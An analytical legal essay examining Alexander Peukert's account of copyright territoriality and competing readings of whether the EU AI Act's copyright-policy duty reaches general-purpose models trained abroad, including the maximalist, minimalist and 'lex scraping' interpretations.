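# Alexander Peukert on territoriality and the EU AI Act's copyright duty for models trained abroad

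## Territoriality in copyright law and Peukert's account of it

Copyright is national law. A novelist holds a German copyright in Germany and a Japanese copyright in Japan, and whether someone may copy the novel depends on the law of the country where the copying happens. Companies that train AI models copy protected works on a very large scale, and they can choose where to do it. Suppose a Japanese company trains a model on servers in Japan, using only material from websites hosted there, and Japanese law permits every step. The company then offers the model in the European Union. Must it show that the training also complied with EU copyright law? Peukert (2024), in *Regulating IP Exclusion/Inclusion on a Global Scale*, discussed nearly the same case and called the answer "far from clear".

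Alexander Peukert is a professor of civil, commercial and information law at Goethe University Frankfurt who has written for more than a decade on how far intellectual property rights reach across borders. He co-chaired the drafting of the copyright chapter in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025.

### The European rules on training data

The Japanese case involves both a 2019 EU copyright directive and the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation that sets conditions for placing AI systems and models on the EU market.

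Developers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlies chatbots, typically use web crawlers to collect hundreds of millions or even billions of texts and pictures. Each saved file is a copy, which copyright law calls a "reproduction". The law reserves reproduction to the rightsholder, so a developer needs either permission or a statutory exception.

Article 4 of Directive 2019/790 contains an exception for text and data mining (TDM). Article 2(2) defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Peukert (2026) explains in *Copyright vs. AI in the European Union* that the exception applies only if the content is lawfully accessible, the developer keeps the copies only for as long as the mining requires, and the rightsholder has not reserved the use. Commercial companies may also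 rely on the exception.

That last condition is the opt-out, which Article 4(3) regulates. A rightsholder who expressly reserves TDM "in an appropriate manner" takes the work out of the exception, so a developer who still wants to use it needs a licence. For content on the open internet, machine-readable means count as appropriate. The best known is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages to leave alone.

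Lawyers disagree about the form an opt-out must take. SACEM, the French collecting society for music, publicly declared an opt-out for its complete repertoire, but it is uncertain whether this binds a developer whose crawler finds one of the songs on someone else's website. Peukert takes the view, in the slides of his Kraków lecture *The relationship between the AI Act and EU copyright law* (2026), that only technical protocols readable by crawlers are sufficient.

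The German copyright scholar Haimo Schack argues that the exception does not cover the training of generative models at all, a view Peukert rejects. In 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court accepted that work on LAION, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images with accompanying metadata, counted as TDM. The decision supports Peukert's position, although compiling a dataset is an earlier step than training a generative model on it. There is also no single EU copyright. The directives harmonise 27 national copyright laws, but member states do not always take the same approach. For example, a draft Polish bill would have excluded the creation of generative models from the national TDM exception.

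Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act separately requires the provider of a general-purpose model (whoever develops it and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark) to "put in place a policy to comply with Union law on copyright". In particular, the provider must identify and respect opt-outs "expressed pursuant to Article 4(3)" of the 2019 directive, using state-of-the-art technologies where necessary. The article itself does not mention where the model is trained.

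According to the third sentence of Recital 106, any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market should comply with the copyright duty "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. The reason, given in the fourth sentence, is to secure a "level playing field" in which no provider gains a competitive advantage in the Union market by applying lower copyright standards than the Union's.

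A recital is one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. It has no binding force of its own. *All AIs on the EU* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, notes, drawing on a legal glossary, that a court may use recitals to interpret an ambiguous article. Recital 106 can therefore help to settle whether Article 53(1)(c) covers foreign training only if the article is ambiguous on that point. If the article plainly covers only acts within the reach of EU copyright law, the recital cannot extend it.

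Article 53(1)(c) refers to a rule of copyright law but is not one itself. In *Copyright in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an early guide to these provisions, Peukert explains that the EU legislature merged two types of law. Copyright is a private right that lets each holder decide who may use the work and on what terms. The AI Act is public law, which imposes general, preventive duties on companies and has authorities enforce them. Peukert calls such duties "meta-regulation" when the legislature lays them over private rights. Given this distinction, a provider can, without contradiction, infringe no EU copyright in Japan and still owe a duty under the AI Act concerning what it did there.

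### A bundle of national copyrights

Because copyright is territorial, the Japanese company infringes no EU copyright by training at home. Territoriality is older than modern copyright. Metzger (2012), in *Intellectual Property (PIL)*, traces it to the privileges that emperors, kings and lesser lords granted from the fourteenth century onwards, each for the granting ruler's territory.

Peukert (2021), in *Network Effects of the International Intellectual Property System*, divides the modern version of territoriality into several propositions. Intellectual property rights are "creatures of statute" rather than products of a universal law of property, and each state decides whether and how far to grant them. A state's law operates only within its territory (objective territoriality), and the state may, in principle, refuse protection to foreigners altogether (subjective territoriality). The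 rights are also independent of one another, so a work may be protected in one country and not in the next. The result is a "mosaic" of more than 190 national and supranational laws. Normative Orders' *Transnational regulation of intellectual property through cooperation* (2024), which describes a research project that Peukert led in Frankfurt, likewise states that there is no world copyright, "at best a bundle of individual national rights", while communication and business constantly cross borders.

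Copyright could have become less territorial. During the negotiations that led to the Berne Convention of 1886, still the central copyright treaty, France pressed for uniform protection across borders. The German delegation objected that states would have too little reason to join a system that protected authors of every nationality. The demand for national control prevailed. Applying the law of a work's country of origin worldwide also lost support over time, because states did not want foreign law to define the scope of protection on their soil, and rightsholders feared that a successful challenge to the right in its home country would destroy it everywhere.

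The copyright treaties therefore "leave territoriality intact but mitigate the problems", as Peukert puts it in his teaching slides *Geoblocking from the Perspective of Copyright Law* (2024). One such measure is national treatment, which obliges each member state to give authors from other member states the protection it gives its own. Minimum rights guarantee those authors a basic level of protection, since national treatment alone would achieve little in a country with a weak copyright law. Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention also forbids formalities, so no state may make protection depend on registration or a similar step.

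When a photographer in Osaka takes a picture, she acquires, without filing anything, what Peukert describes as an automatic bundle of more than 190 copyrights. Subjective territoriality has largely disappeared for her, since treaty members may not refuse her protection because she is a foreigner. Objective territoriality remains, because her French right concerns what people do in France and French law determines its content. The treaties have extended copyright to nearly every country but left it to operate under each country's own law, so a photograph can be protected almost everywhere and a developer can still find a country whose law permits copying it.

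When a dispute crosses borders, a court must first determine which of these laws to apply. Under the rule known as *lex loci protectionis*, the law of the place of protection, the court applies the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, which need not be the country where the claimant sues. Article 8(1) of the Rome II Regulation, which determines the law applicable to non-contractual claims, sets out this rule for courts in the EU. For example, a German court that hears a claim about copying in France applies French copyright law.

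A rightsholder cannot successfully invoke German copyright against a developer for training in Japan, because no copying took place in Germany. *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on enforcement in Germany, treats providers who train outside the EU as beyond the reach of EU copyright law, citing Article 8(1) as the reason.

### Where an act takes place

All of this presupposes that an act has a location. For a reproduction, that is usually easy to determine, since it happens where the copy is made. For a training run, this is where the servers are. Peukert relies on this rule in the 2024 research paper and supports it with a 2010 judgment of the German Federal Court of Justice about thumbnails in an image search engine. Not everyone accepts the rule. Schack, for example, would apply the law of the country where the AI developer is domiciled, so that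 a German company could not avoid German copyright law by renting servers abroad.

According to Peukert, the law has traditionally located broadcasting where the broadcaster feeds the signal into the chain of transmission. For on-demand content, Article 8 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 gives authors the exclusive right to make works available so that members of the public can reach them "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them", and Peukert locates this act where the user has access. Somebody who uploads a film to a server in Canada thus also makes it available in Germany and Brazil if people there can open it. The uploader needs the rights for every such country or must block access from countries where they lack the rights. Streaming services routinely block access in this way, which is called geoblocking.

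The EU has softened the consequences of territoriality for a few cases within its own borders. For example, a 1993 directive places a satellite broadcast under the law of a single member state, the country of origin. Peukert's slides list no comparable effort at the global level, where he put only a minus sign.

A streaming company cannot avoid German copyright law by moving its servers, because the relevant act takes place where the audience is. A developer who copies works for training has no audience at that stage, so the relevant act takes place where the machines are, and the developer chooses that location. If a chatbot later shows a user in Munich a recognisable passage from a protected novel, the claim concerns the output, and Peukert notes that claims about output remain subject to the law of each country in which the provider distributes the model.

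### Extraterritorial rules and the case for scrutinising them

Peukert examined the limits of territoriality long before the AI Act. His chapter *Territoriality and Extraterritoriality in Intellectual Property Law*, written in 2010 and published in 2012 in the volume *Beyond Territoriality*, covers patents, trademarks and copyright, drawing mostly on American and German law. According to its abstract, territoriality has distinct dimensions in substantive law, private international law and the international conventions. Peukert sees two opposite tendencies. Some lawyers think too rigidly in territorial terms, especially about whether a court may hear a case concerning a foreign right. In other cases, states unilaterally expand their jurisdiction and apply their own law to activity in other territories.

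Peukert argues that the second tendency is possible because the territoriality principle contains a loophole. The rules on the place of an act suggest how such a loophole can arise. Territoriality limits a national law to events within the national territory, but each legislature largely defines which events count. A legislature can choose a domestic event, such as a sale, an import or a user's click, and attach a condition about what someone did abroad. The law is then territorial in form but in effect also reaches conduct abroad.

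Peukert sorts the extraterritorial rules by their primary purpose. Inbound regulation shields a territory from the spillover of activities elsewhere. Outbound regulation aims to enforce the local regime against activities and effects in foreign territories. The US Patent Act can illustrate both. Under section 271(g), a company may infringe an American patent by importing a product made abroad with a process patented in the United States, which protects the American market from the results of foreign manufacturing. Under section 271(f), a company may infringe by shipping the components of a patented invention out of the United States for assembly abroad, so American law restricts production for foreign markets.

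In this vocabulary, recital 106 is worded as inbound regulation. It is meant to prevent an advantage "in the Union market", and the duty attaches when a model is placed on that market. It closely resembles the import rule for patented processes, since both apply to a product at the border and depend on how it was made. A rule with an inbound purpose can still have large effects abroad, because a provider that wants to sell in Europe must organise its training accordingly, wherever that training happens.

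Peukert concludes in the 2010 chapter that unilateral "extraterritorialism" deserves as much scrutiny as an overly rigid "territorialism". He is calling for scrutiny, not condemnation, so it would be wrong to read him there as opposing every rule with effects abroad. His conclusion also gives little support to the view that territoriality settles such questions by itself. On this approach, both a state that extends its law to foreign conduct and a lawyer who insists on territorial limits have to justify their positions.

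In his Kraków lecture of April 2026, Peukert set the "strict territoriality" of copyright beside the third sentence of recital 106 and asked whether that sentence is a valid argument for subjecting reproductions in third countries to EU copyright law itself. He ended his slides with this question and left it open. It goes further than whether the AI Act's duty covers foreign training. A positive answer would give rightsholders claims for infringement, whereas the duty alone is for authorities to enforce.

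### Training under copyright law alone

In his 2024 research paper, Peukert describes how copyright law would apply without the AI Act. If a developer trains a model exclusively on servers in one country, only that country's copyright law governs the reproductions, under territoriality and *lex loci protectionis*. Once the courts there confirm that the reproductions are permissible, the developer can release the model anywhere in the world without infringing copyright because, on Peukert's view, the finished model does not contain copies of the training works. Rightsholders could sue over the training only in the country where it took place, with little prospect of success.

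Several countries were candidates in 2024, though none offered certainty. In the United States, a developer could invoke fair use, the general clause that permits some unlicensed uses. Japan's Copyright Act allows even commercial use of works in data analysis, unless the use unreasonably prejudices the copyright owner. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said in March 2024 that this proviso should apply where a model's output competes with the works used to train it, or where a developer ignores or circumvents technical opt-outs. The Japanese exception is therefore narrower than its reputation suggests, and the company in the opening example could not assume its training was legal.

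Peukert infers from these rules that developers could select an AI-friendly jurisdiction and thereby trigger "a regulatory race to the bottom", in which states that want the industry compete to offer it weak copyright rules. He presents this as a consequence of the legal structure and cites no developer that has moved its training to benefit from weaker rules. The inference also depends on the premise that the model contains no copies of the works it was trained on. If it did, each distribution of the model could involve a further reproduction in the country of destination, and the choice of a training site would protect the developer much less. Courts in Munich and London have since reached opposite conclusions on whether a model contains such copies.

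Even in 2024 Peukert considered the scenario less likely than it would once have been, because of rules in China as well as the EU. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers who serve the Chinese public to use training data from lawful sources and to process it without infringing intellectual property rights. It is just as unclear how far that duty extends to training outside China.

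## Three readings of the duty on models trained abroad

The Japanese provider's only connection to the EU is that it later places its model on the EU market. Peukert sets out three readings of Article 53(1)(c), which differ on whether this is enough for the duty to apply. On the maximalist reading, it is enough. On the minimalist reading, the duty covers only acts to which EU copyright law already applies. Under what he calls the "lex scraping" approach, the duty depends on whether the provider scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU.

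### Public duties laid over private rights

The maximalist reading relies on the difference between copyright and meta-regulation, the public-law duties that authorities enforce. In *Copyright and the meta-regulation of intermediary services and artificial intelligence*, a 2024 post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, Peukert describes both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and other intermediaries in the EU, as meta-regulation. Codes of conduct specify the duties under both laws in more detail, and each company must then implement them. Very large platforms, for instance, must manage the risk that users share infringing material. One pirated film does not prove a breach, because a platform breaches this duty only if its procedures are generally ineffective.

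Suppose the Japanese provider's crawler overlooks one valid opt-out. If EU copyright law applied, the rightsholder would have a claim for that copy. Under the AI Act, the authorities would instead have to examine whether the provider's methods for finding opt-outs generally work, and Peukert notes that the principle of proportionality excludes a zero-tolerance standard. He also thinks rightsholders can do little more than complain to the authorities. The Wolters Kluwer commentary on enforcement in Germany disagrees and argues that German tort law should allow rightsholders to sue over a breach of the duty.

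It is also unclear what the provider's policy would have to contain. EU copyright law consists largely of directives, which each member state implements in its own law, whereas the AI Act binds companies directly. Peukert asks whether a provider needs one uniform copyright policy or 27 policies, each limited to one member state, but does not answer. German law is the obvious starting point for a developer in Munich, but a developer in Osaka has no comparable link to any one member state. Even if it owes the duty, it may not know which country's version of EU copyright law to follow.

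Peukert finds the same regulatory approach in China. Article 4(3) of its 2023 interim measures requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI to respect intellectual property rights, and Article 7 adds duties on training data. Like the AI Act, the measures do not regulate development as long as nothing reaches the domestic public or market. The European duty is more specific because Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act names a particular kind of reservation of rights that the provider must respect.

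### The maximalist reading

Article 2(1)(a) applies the AI Act to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Peukert points out that other EU laws already work this way. Competition law can reach conduct abroad that affects the internal market, and the DSA covers services for users in the Union wherever the provider is based. Taken alone, however, Article 2(1)(a) determines only which providers are bound and leaves open which of their acts count.

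Peukert also relies on the structure of the Act. Because the Act does not apply to a model under development that never reaches the EU market, he thinks a universal scope follows logically. Presumably, he reasons that placing a model on the market triggers the duty, which then extends back to the training, wherever it happened.

He also relies on the aim of a level playing field. Suppose two companies sell competing chatbots in Munich. One trained its model in Germany and had to leave out every novel with a valid opt-out or pay for a licence. If the other trained in Japan and could ignore the opt-outs, it would have a cost advantage in Munich merely because of where it put its servers. Under Recital 106, no provider should gain this kind of advantage, and Peukert treats the recital as confirmation of the broad scope.

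On this reading, Peukert writes, "meta-regulation overcomes the territorial limits of copyright law". The Japanese provider has to respect opt-outs even on Japanese websites, and if it did not do so during development, it may not place the model on the EU market. The result is the same if some of the scraped sites are hosted in Frankfurt or Dublin.

João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, traces this result to product safety law. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025), a policy brief for which the Lisbon Council received support from Meta and Google, explains that whoever offers a model in the EU must comply with EU law, wherever it was trained. The comparison is helpful up to a point. A toy with toxic paint is still toxic in the EU, even if the paint was legal where the toy was made, but on Peukert's view a finished model contains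 no copies of the works used to train it. A ban on the Japanese model would therefore concern how the provider made it, and the model itself might be indistinguishable from one that complies.

Quintais (2025, *Computer Law & Security Review*) finds it odd to sanction a provider for failing to comply with EU copyright law when it has followed all the copyright rules that applied to it. I think this objection is weaker than it looks if the duty is meta-regulation, because a public-law condition for market access can apply even if no one infringed a private right.

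Malte Stieper and Michael Denga go further than Peukert and defend the broad scope on doctrinal and economic grounds in *The international reach of EU copyright through the AI Act*. According to Quintais, they argue that the EU copyright directives acquire direct effect against private companies outside the EU, and that providers can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Yet they accept that offering a model in a member state does not connect the earlier copying abroad to that state. Their case therefore rests on the AI Act, since copyright law alone would not support the broad scope.

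Eleonora Rosati, another copyright scholar, does try to apply copyright law to training abroad. As Quintais describes her argument, EU law may govern copying abroad if the copying is functionally essential to a model that people can use in the EU. He replies that both copyright law and the AI Act treat training a model and making it available as separate activities. Rosati's approach would also have heavier consequences than the maximalist reading, because the Japanese provider would be infringing copyright and rightsholders could sue.

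### The minimalist reading

The opposing case starts from the wording of Article 53(1)(c), which requires the provider to respect reservations "expressed pursuant to" Article 4(3) of the 2019 directive. Peukert explains that, on the minimalist reading, Article 4(3) does not apply on Japanese territory, so a Japanese news site's opt-out is not expressed pursuant to it, even if the site uses the same robots.txt file as a German one. The provider therefore has no reservation from that site to identify or comply with.

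This argument seems too quick, because the website's location does not determine whether the reservation falls under the directive. If a developer in Munich scraped the Japanese site, German copyright law would govern the copies made in Munich, and the site's robots.txt file could count as a valid opt-out under Article 4(3). The Japanese provider falls outside the directive because it makes its copies in Japan.

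Peukert's other argument for the minimalist reading avoids this difficulty. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for complying with Union copyright law, which protects only against acts in the EU, so the policy can "logically only extend" to such acts. He cites *Wintersteiger* for the territorial limit, but that 2012 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice concerned a national trade mark, so it supports the limit in copyright by analogy.

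EAPIL's *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* (2025), a post on a private international law blog, treats the choice of law and the territorial reach of the chosen law as separate steps. A novelist who invokes German copyright against the Japanese provider can have German law applied, but the claim fails because that law does not reach training abroad. The post describes this approach as fairly clear until the AI Act "muddled" it.

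The Munich District Court followed the same territorial logic on 31 July 2026, when it applied US copyright law to training copies that the music company Suno had made in the United States, Conventus Law reports. The court rejected Suno's fair use defence and prohibited the copying. It also accepted jurisdiction over the American training under a venue rule for collecting societies, although Peukert had expected in 2024 that rightsholders could sue over training only where it took place. The judgment supports the minimalist premise about which copyright law governs foreign copying, but it concerned infringement and leaves the scope of the AI Act's duty open.

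Under the minimalist reading, the provider in Japan has to do very little. Scannell (2025), in *All AIs on the EU AI Act's Copyright Provisions*, describes a possible version in which a provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but the policy matters only where that law applies. The Japanese company could write such a policy, train only in Japan and never have to use it.

The Wolters Kluwer commentary objects that the minimalist reading contradicts the wording of recital 106, and the objection is persuasive. If only copying in the EU counted, there would be little reason to say that the duty holds regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copying takes place. A defender of the minimalist reading has to argue that the recital goes beyond what the article allows.

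Now suppose some of the scraped websites are hosted in Frankfurt. The crawler sends its requests from Japan, the Frankfurt server delivers the pages, and the provider saves them in Osaka. If the relevant copy is the file in Osaka, EU copyright law still does not apply and the minimalist result stays the same. Quintais, however, considers web scraping the clearest example of an activity with a point of attachment to EU territory, and concludes that the provider should have to respect EU copyright law, including opt-outs.

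### Lex scraping

Under Peukert's intermediate option, the duty depends on where the scraped servers are located, regardless of where the provider copied or trained. In the original example, the provider scraped no EU-hosted site, so it owes no duty regarding its training. If it scrapes the sites in Frankfurt, the duty applies even though the training takes place in Japan.

Peukert sees one advantage of the test in its fit with the acts that Article 53(1)(c) addresses, which are scraping websites with bots and excluding those bots through machine-readable reservations. He also argues that Article 4(3) gives rightsholders "a de facto right to control access" to their content. A crawler that respects robots.txt reads the file before it collects the page, so the opt-out takes effect at the server, before any training begins. If a publisher hosts its articles in Frankfurt and controls access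 to them there, Peukert considers it justified to make the provider respect those controls, wherever it takes the articles afterwards.

Peukert does not say how much of the training data the duty would cover. Under his formula, Article 53(1)(c) applies if the provider scraped EU-hosted websites, which could mean that scraping one German site brings the whole dataset under the duty. His reasoning supports a narrower duty to respect only the opt-outs on those sites.

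Peukert concedes that the location of a server is "a more or less random point of attachment". Nationality plays no part in his test, so a French novelist whose text sits on a server in Osaka would get no protection, while a Japanese novelist whose text sits on one in Dublin would. Scannell nevertheless describes the approach as protecting the reservations of EU rightsholders.

He answers that rightsholders can choose. Those particularly worried about AI training, such as press publishers, could store their content only on access-controlled servers in the EU. Providers would then have to comply or risk the European Commission restricting the model's availability. This is a reasonable answer for a newspaper that runs its own website, but it does little for a photographer whose pictures other people have posted all over the internet. It also suits only some kinds of opt-out. Quintais distinguishes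 location-based measures, which concern where content is hosted, from asset-based ones, which are tied to the content itself. A reservation in an image's metadata can stay with the image when it is copied to a server in Japan, but it would not count there under the lex scraping test.

Another gap arises because many developers use datasets from third parties such as Common Crawl, which scrapes the web and publishes the results. Quintais notes that these organisations have no duties under Article 53 because they do not provide general-purpose models, which makes it difficult to see how a model provider could ensure that opt-outs remain effective. The problem arises on any reading, but it is especially awkward for a test that depends on whether "the model provider" did the scraping. Under a literal reading of that test, the Japanese company could avoid the duty by downloading someone else's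 copy of the Frankfurt sites.

The Wolters Kluwer commentary raises a more basic doubt by pointing out that the legal text does not distinguish content by where it is hosted. This is the most serious objection. Peukert can show that his test suits the subject matter of Article 53(1)(c), but neither the article nor recital 106 mentions the location of websites, and the recital refers to "any provider".

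Quintais has the opposite complaint. He thinks the option is unnecessary because ordinary territoriality already makes a provider respect EU copyright law when it scrapes in the EU. That holds only if scraping a Frankfurt server from Japan counts as a relevant act in the EU, and he does not identify a copy made in the EU. Under Peukert's test, the provider owes a public-law duty under the AI Act, whereas if Quintais is right, EU copyright law itself applies and a provider that ignores an opt-out may face infringement claims from rightsholders.

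### How far Peukert commits himself

Several commentators present lex scraping as Peukert's position. Quintais writes that Peukert "advances" it, although a footnote adds that Peukert identifies problems with it. The Wolters Kluwer commentary, which cites Peukert's earlier *Primer* on copyright in the AI Act, uses the word "suggests". Scannell first says that Peukert "hints at" a solution, then a few paragraphs later calls it "Peukert's proposal". He also credits Peukert with arguing that foreign providers need room to operate unhampered by conflicting legal regimes, but the paragraphs he cites from the research paper do not contain that argument.

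In that paper, Peukert introduces the option with the words "one could also consider". He gives its benefits, names its main problem and offers a partial answer. In his summary, he leaves out lex scraping and states that the AI safety laws of the EU and China "arguably extend" their copyright laws to training abroad. This is much closer to the maximalist reading, though "arguably" qualifies the claim. He also never refutes the minimalist arguments he has just set out.

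He had sounded more sceptical in the Wolters Kluwer post of June 2024, a few weeks before the research paper came out in July. In the post, he called it "doubtful" whether scope rules based on market effects overcome the territoriality principle, and gave training outside the EU as an example.

Peukert's April 2026 Tokyo slides, *Copyright vs. AI in the European Union*, list the words of recital 106 under the scope of Article 53(1)(c), with no question mark and no mention of the other readings. A different slide puts a question mark on whether EU copyright law itself applies to training in third countries. Slides are weak evidence of a considered view, and another slide in the lecture sums up the duty as "do not infringe", which a provider in Japan could satisfy without changing anything. On balance, Peukert seems to lean towards a broad scope for the AI Act's duty. He examined lex scraping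 as a possibility, but there is little evidence that he adopted it.

### The race to the top

Peukert argues that if the duty's broad scope makes release in the EU depend on how a provider trained its model, the provider can no longer rely on the law of the training country alone. It has to align its training with the copyright rules of every country where it wants to release the model, and in practice with the strictest of them. He therefore expects AI safety laws to "trigger a race to the top" in the global market, whereas copyright law alone might have set off a race to the bottom.

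States would run the race to the bottom, but in the race to the top that Peukert describes, companies raise their standards to keep access to markets. This can happen even if no other state changes its law. Japan could keep its permissive exception, but a Japanese company with customers in Europe would still have to respect opt-outs that Japanese law allows it to ignore. Scannell also expects other jurisdictions to follow the EU, making copyright rules for AI more alike.

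Peukert thinks this explains how the EU can export its standards without leading AI development, since providers want access to its market. Lawyers call this influence the "Brussels Effect". Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, sees a conflict between the ambition to export standards and the territoriality of copyright, and thinks it creates legal uncertainty for developers.

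The prediction depends on the maximalist reading. If the minimalist reading is correct, the Japanese provider can enter the EU market without adjusting its training. Under lex scraping, it could avoid the duty by not scraping sites hosted in the EU. Even on the maximalist reading, a provider could avoid following the strictest rules everywhere by training a separate model for Europe, or by staying out of the EU if compliance would cost more than the market is worth.

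## Whether the broad reading conflicts with international copyright principles

The maximalist reading makes respect for opt-outs a condition of selling a model in the EU, so a provider that dislikes the EU's conditions can keep its model out. Japanese copyright law continues to govern the copying in Japan. Saying that EU copyright law itself governs that copying would be a much stronger claim. The provider would then infringe European copyrights by copying works in Osaka, and a novelist could sue it for damages.

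Even Peukert does not always keep the two claims separate. His 2024 research paper distinguishes copyright from the public-law duties added to it, but in his summary he warns that providers who obeyed the law of the training country may face "further copyright liability". Under his own distinction, the AI Act exposes them to measures by the authorities but does not change their liability for copyright infringement.

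The stronger claim conflicts with territoriality, and *lex loci protectionis* does not resolve the conflict, because that rule only selects the applicable law. A condition for market access is formally compatible with both rules, since no court has to treat the file in Osaka as an infringement of a European right. But it is in tension with the more general idea that each state decides what people may do on its own territory. In *Infringing AI*, a 2024 article on liability for AI outputs, Rosati defends the AI Act's approach but accepts that it raises concerns about sovereignty and international comity, the respect states owe one another's laws. She adds that it "potentially" also affects the territoriality of copyright.

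Milejska imagines an American developer that trains its model in the United States, sells it in the EU and is sued for infringement in Germany. The developer may defeat the claim by invoking fair use but still face penalties under the AI Act for ignoring opt-outs. Fair use would matter only if the claimant relied on US copyright, since a claim under German copyright would fail before fair use came up. The defence can also fail, as it did for Suno in Munich.

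Milejska describes the result as a "direct conflict" between two legal regimes, which is too strong in the Japanese provider's case. Japanese law may allow the provider to ignore an opt-out but does not require it to, so the provider can obey both legal systems by respecting the opt-out. Japan could still object, because its legislature decided that data analysis should generally not depend on the rightsholder's permission, and a Japanese company with customers in Europe would lose part of that freedom at home.

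### The question Peukert leaves open

In the 2024 paper, Peukert calls territoriality "universally accepted" but writes that meta-regulation overcomes the territorial limits of copyright. These statements are compatible if meta-regulation is something other than copyright, but they don't establish whether international law permits overcoming those limits this way.

Peukert mentions possible conflict with international copyright principles only in a footnote to his conclusion that a non-compliant model may not enter the EU market. There he declines to examine whether such a ban would be "consistent with the rules applicable at international level". He therefore leaves the question open even for the weaker claim that compliance is a condition for market access.

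For the quoted words, he cites *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove a defamatory comment about her. The Court held that the EU's e-commerce directive did not prevent a national court from ordering the comment's removal worldwide, as long as the order stayed within the framework of international law. The Court did not spell out what international law requires, so the case gives Peukert little help in answering that question.

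A worldwide removal order limits what people in Japan can read, whereas people in Japan can still use a model that the EU keeps off its own market. In this respect, the AI Act interferes less with other countries, although it puts more pressure on how companies there make their products.

Peukert's *Primer* on copyright in the AI Act, which appeared shortly before the paper, seems to concentrate on difficulties within EU law. Stieper and Denga cite it repeatedly and report that he criticizes merging copyright with public regulation and giving EU copyright directives direct effect against private companies. These objections concern how the EU built the duty, so they would apply even if every other country agreed to it.

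His older distinction between inbound and outbound regulation would be useful here, but he does not apply it to recital 106 in the 2024 paper or in the slides of his 2026 lectures. He would presumably classify the recital as inbound. Milejska independently supports this classification by contrasting the AI Act, which regulates services coming into the EU market, with EU data protection law, which applies to companies abroad that handle the personal data of people in the Union. A state's interest in what companies sell on its territory is hard to dispute. The difficulty is that the copying takes place in Japan and only the finished model enters the EU.

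### Product safety law and the "remote effect"

Stieper and Denga give the fullest defence of the condition for market access. Like Peukert's maximalist reading, their argument starts from Article 2, which makes placement on the EU market decisive. They compare the AI Act to a supply chain law, which makes market access depend on how a product was made. This gives EU copyright law what they call a "remote effect", but the Act does not classify the copying in Osaka as an infringement or treat it as having happened in Europe.

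They admit that this is a novel use of product safety law, which traditionally protects consumers' life and health and has little to do with authors, but they answer that nothing in EU law limits the aims such legislation may pursue. This argument is convincing under EU law, but it does not explain why Japan should accept the effects.

They also offer an answer to Peukert's question of whether a provider needs one copyright policy or 27. They argue that a policy should be measured against the minimum content of the EU directives, not the details of each national law. A provider in Osaka would then not have to choose between German and French copyright law. They reach this result by giving the directives direct effect against companies, which is controversial because directives normally bind member states. This step may be unnecessary, since one could say that Article 53(1)(c) incorporates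 the directive's standard.

The broad reading affects creators around the world. Suppose a novelist in Chicago blocks AI crawlers from her website, and an American company copies her novel in California. If American courts regard the copying as fair use, her opt-out makes no difference under US law. According to Stieper and Denga, the company must still respect it if it wants to offer the model in the EU. The later sale is the only connection to Europe. Stieper and Denga say it is unclear whether the legislature considered this worldwide effect.

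Whether the broad reading goes too far depends on the EU's aim. According to Recital 106, the aim is equal conditions of competition in the EU market. On that view, a California company that offers its model in Germany would have to respect a Chicago novelist's opt-out, because a German developer who copied her website in Germany would have to respect it too. If the aim were instead to protect European authors, enforcing her opt-out against the California company would make little sense.

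Stieper and Denga also make the economic argument that authors suffer their loss only when the provider brings the model to market. This is less persuasive and is hard to reconcile with an earlier part of their article, where they argue that copyright should encourage competition from new and different works, and that a threat to old business models does not justify more protection. On that view, competition from a chatbot is not a loss that copyright should prevent. The remaining loss is the licence fee that the provider did not pay, but Japanese and EU law may differ on whether it owed one.

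They also say openly that the European market partly makes up for the EU's shrinking influence in bodies such as the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that administers the main copyright treaties. A critic could object that the EU is using its market to obtain standards that other states would not accept in a treaty.

Other German commentators are less sure that the duty is compatible with territoriality. Stieper and Denga cite David Bomhard and Jonas Siglmüller, who describe it as a duty of "hypothetical" compliance with EU copyright law abroad, and Franz Hofmann, who sees at least an indirect conflict. Stieper and Denga themselves write that the provider's responsibility "conflicts with" territoriality and *lex loci protectionis*, and in the next sentence that it does not depart from them. Both statements can be true if the first concerns the duty's practical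 effect and the second its legal form.

### What a recital can add

Quintais doubts that the EU legislature created even the condition for market access. Like a minimalist, he reads Article 53(1)(c) as covering only acts to which Union copyright law applies. Only recital 106 supports the broad reading, and he objects that it goes beyond the article, and may even contradict it, when a recital cannot create duties. He also finds it questionable to override a basic principle of copyright with a non-binding recital in a law that deals with copyright only indirectly.

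This argument is decisive against the stronger claim, because no article of the AI Act changes the Rome II Regulation or extends the reproduction right to foreign countries, and the recital cannot do so alone. It is much weaker against the market condition, because Stieper and Denga derive that condition from Articles 2 and 53 and use the recital only to choose between two possible meanings of "comply". Quintais calls his own reading of the article the "logical assumption", thereby conceding that the article does not state it.

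Stieper and Denga also consider a milder minimalist view, on which every provider needs a policy but the policy matters only where EU copyright law applies. This view does not require dismissing the recital altogether, because it fits the recital's third sentence reasonably well. It does not fit the fourth, because a policy that changes nothing in Japan would not prevent the competitive advantage that concerned the EU.

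Stieper and Denga also cite an October 2023 paper by the Spanish Council presidency that referred to compliance with "applicable Union copyright law". That wording would have favoured the narrower view. The final article omits "applicable", although it is hard to know how much the negotiators meant by this. They conclude that the legislature deliberately bound all providers to EU standards.

### Copying abroad for use in Europe

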